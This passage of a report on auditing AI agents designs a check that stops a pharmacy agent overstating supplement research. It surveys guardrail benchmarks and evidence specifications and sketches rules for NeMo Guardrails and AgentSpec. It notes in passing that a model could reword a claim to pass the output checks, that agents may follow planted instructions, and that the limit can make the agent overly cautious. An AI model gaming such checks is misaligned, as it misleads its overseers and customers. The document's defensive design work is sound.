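Rules in the prompt failed on every hostile prompt, which is strong evidence against relying on them, at least with this model. The comparison with the filter is less convincing because Ahn and Kim count every refusal as a loss of usefulness. The filter scores 88 out of 120 on this measure, but most of the loss comes from refusing hostile prompts, which many companies would want. It also refused four ordinary questions, which does make it less useful, though so few could be due to chance ($p = 0.13$). The filter was a simple one made for this experiment, so the result doesn't show how a commercial guardrail would have done.

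The evaluation did not test whether the promoted statements are correct or whether the answers would help an investor. The checks on the finished answer examine its references, links and structure, and search it for leaks and recommendations. A model could probably change "users reported" to "makes" and pass them all. The template avoids this because it doesn't reword the statement.

### Evidence for claims about an agent

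Companies also make claims about the agents themselves, such as "our agent never overstates research". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, offer a method for making such claims checkable. The claim must specify a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching the verdict. They apply the method to six common claims:

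| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Identifiers of the model, tools and controls in the run records that match those in force | Whether the documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | A match, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach | Actions that bypass every recorded path |
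| A person approves every external transmission | A permission from the authorisation server that a user approved and that covers the exact action | What the approver understood |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text and version, applied to the action and approval records | Rules that depend on meaning |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures checked against keys that another party holds, and a record that the agent doesn't write | Events that no other record covers |
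| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The exact version tested, a comparison with a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

In their worked example, a firm claims that a person approves every external e-mail. For one e-mail, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the authorisation server has no permission that covers it. This exception contradicts the claim. For another e-mail, the server's log for that hour is missing, so the verdict is "undecidable". The researchers constructed these records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example doesn't show how often an auditor could obtain such records in practice.

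These records can't show whether a statement breaks the pharmacy's rule against overstating research, because that depends on what the statement means. A claim limit would make part of the rule auditable, because the chain could then include the table it used and the version in force.

*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) is a specification with open-source reference software. It defines 58 agent behaviours and the kinds of evidence that each verdict needs. For example, to conclude that an agent followed a planted instruction, an evaluator must cite both the planted text and something the agent did, such as a tool call, because the planted text alone shows only an attempted attack.

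Each claim about an agent has one of seven states: pass, fail, not applicable, unresolved, invalid evidence, incomplete evidence or evaluator error. Only passes and failures count towards a score, so missing evidence never counts as a pass. A verdict counts as proven only if code or a person reached it and it cites evidence of what the agent did. Indirect evidence of the behaviour must also reappear in every repeat of the test.

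A model judge's verdict can therefore send an agent to human review, but it can't block a release by itself. If a judge found that the pharmacy agent had overstated a study, a person would have to confirm that finding before it counted as proven. These rules make the basis of a verdict clear, but they don't make the judge more accurate. Bousetouane also warns that "proven" only means proven under the specification's rules, since code and records can also be wrong.

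*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. Its software checks whether the record of the advice is complete, the evidence is valid, the hazard is correctly understood, the action is within the model's authority and the plant's procedures, and the predicted physical result is acceptable. Advice that fails any check gets no overall score, whereas a grounding score averaged over sentences can stay high despite an unsupported sentence. Advice to wait, verify or call a supervisor can also pass, so a model doesn't have to propose a repair on poor evidence.

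ADMITBench is a working benchmark with test cases for two plants, a chemical reactor and a distillation column. It evaluates advice offline and doesn't intervene in a running plant. Misra and colleagues do not claim that the method already works for other plants or that advice that passes is safe to follow.

### A claim limit for the pharmacy

The pharmacy chain can build a small claim limit from these ideas. A model first extracts the claim from the draft and grades it on certainty, generality, cause and size. A schema restricts each grade to a fixed list of values. For "This supplement makes adults sleep longer", the model should return "fact", "adults in general", "cause" and "no size given".

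Code then reads the evidence record for P0417, where a librarian has entered "observational", "40 adults", "self-reported sleep" and "20 minutes longer". The agent can't change this record. Zhao and colleagues point out that how much a record can be trusted depends on who wrote it and who could alter it.

Next, the code looks up the limit in a table that the chain's pharmacists have agreed on. This one is invented:

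| Evidence in the record | Certainty | People | Link | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Observational studies only | Finding of a study | Those studied | Association | As reported in the study |
| Randomised trials with fewer than 1,000 people in total | Finding of a trial | Those studied | Cause | As reported in the trial |
| Randomised trials with 1,000 people or more in total | Fact | Adults in general | Cause | Range across the trials |

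A sentence about a finding must also keep the study's own measure, so self-reported sleep must still be described as "reported". The row for observational studies has no minimum number of participants because a larger survey of the same kind still couldn't settle whether the supplement works, as the test in *Knowledization* shows.

The code compares the draft with the limit, property by property:

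| Property | Draft | Limit for P0417 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Fact | Finding of a study | Too strong |
| People | Adults in general | Those studied | Too strong |
| Link | Cause | Association | Too strong |
| Size | None given | About 20 minutes | Within the limit |

The draft has three failures, and one is enough to reject it. The code then fills in a template from the record to produce "In one study of 40 adults, users reported sleeping about 20 minutes longer than non-users."

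A template prevents new overstatements, but the chain would need a separate template for each kind of outcome, such as pain or blood pressure. The chain could instead have the model rewrite the sentence and then run the check again. This is more flexible, but the model could write another overstatement that the extraction step misses.

The new sentence weakens the draft's claim but also adds the 20 minutes. The operation in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* can only weaken a claim, so it would leave the number out. The pharmacy has good reason to include it, since the record supports it and a pharmacist can judge whether 20 minutes is worth the price.

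If the search had found only the manufacturer's leaflet, the record would contain no study. The code would then withhold the draft, and the agent would reply that it had found no study of the supplement's effect on sleep.

### Where the step would run

In NeMo Guardrails, the claim limit would be a Python action that runs as an output rail after the model writes its reply. The note to the branches needs the same check, so a flow would have to call the action before the e-mail tool sends the note. Both checks need the older LLMRails engine because IORails doesn't run custom actions.

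In AgentSpec, the check would be a predicate. It can read the number of the paper from the trajectory and look up the evidence record. A rule for the e-mail could look like this:

```text
rule @claim_limit_email
trigger SendEmail
check
  exceeds_claim_limit
enforce
  llm_self_examine
end
```

A second rule with the trigger `agent_finish` would cover the final answer. With self-examination, the model does the rewriting, and the new version has to pass the same check. To use the template instead, the developer could use `invoke_action` to send the corrected note.

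In Guardrails AI, the check would be the validator `WithinClaimLimit` from the previous section, attached to the `answer` field. The validator can return the template sentence as its corrected value, and the `fix` response replaces the draft with that sentence. This covers the answer but not the body of an e-mail, which the developer would have to validate separately.

### Where it can fail

Every step after the extraction depends on the model's grades. Suppose the draft is "In one study of 40 adults, this supplement added about 20 minutes of reported sleep." The word "added" makes this a causal claim. If the model grades it as an association, the code finds nothing wrong and lets the sentence through.

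A model can also miss a claim. In "This supplement makes adults sleep longer and is safe with other medicines", the second claim is more dangerous, and the study contains no evidence for it. If an extractor finds 95 percent of claims and its misses are independent, it finds every claim in a five-claim note only 77 percent of the time.

Jiao and colleagues measured a similar problem in their generated scenes. Only 17 percent of the claims their system should have found (30,749 of 177,760) were both produced and correctly matched to objects. Their task was very different from reading a sentence, so a language model may do far better on the pharmacy's drafts. But any claim the extractor misses never reaches the later checks.

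A mistake in the evidence record is harder to notice because the rest of the process still works correctly. If the librarian had entered "randomised" for P0417, the code would have used the row for small trials and permitted the sentence "In one trial of 40 adults, this supplement lengthened reported sleep by about 20 minutes." The log would show a correct look-up and a pass. Two people could enter each record separately, and the software could treat any disagreement as unresolved and never pass it.

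Records also go out of date. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, became known for discovering 43 new materials. The journal later published a correction, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* now supports only the narrower claim that A-Lab automatically made and analysed a set of target compounds. Further checks are needed to establish how many of them were new. A record from before the correction would still permit the stronger claim.

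Experts can also disagree about the table. Scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer without running a trial that assigned people to smoke, but the pharmacy's table would permit only "smokers get lung cancer more often". The pharmacists could add a row for large, consistent bodies of observational evidence, but they would have to agree on what counts as large and consistent. The boundary of 1,000 people is also arbitrary, since a trial with 990 participants is hardly weaker evidence than one with 1,010. The chain should store the table's version with each verdict so that an auditor can reconstruct old decisions after the pharmacists revise the table.

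The limit can also make the agent too cautious, because it depends only on the evidence in the record. If twenty large trials had tested a medicine but the search returned only one small survey, the agent would write "In one study of 40 adults" about a well-established effect, and a pharmacist might wrongly advise against the medicine. Staff who read "In one study" in every answer may also stop noticing it. To measure the excess caution, the chain could run a few dozen claims that its pharmacists consider well established through the whole process and count how many come out weaker.
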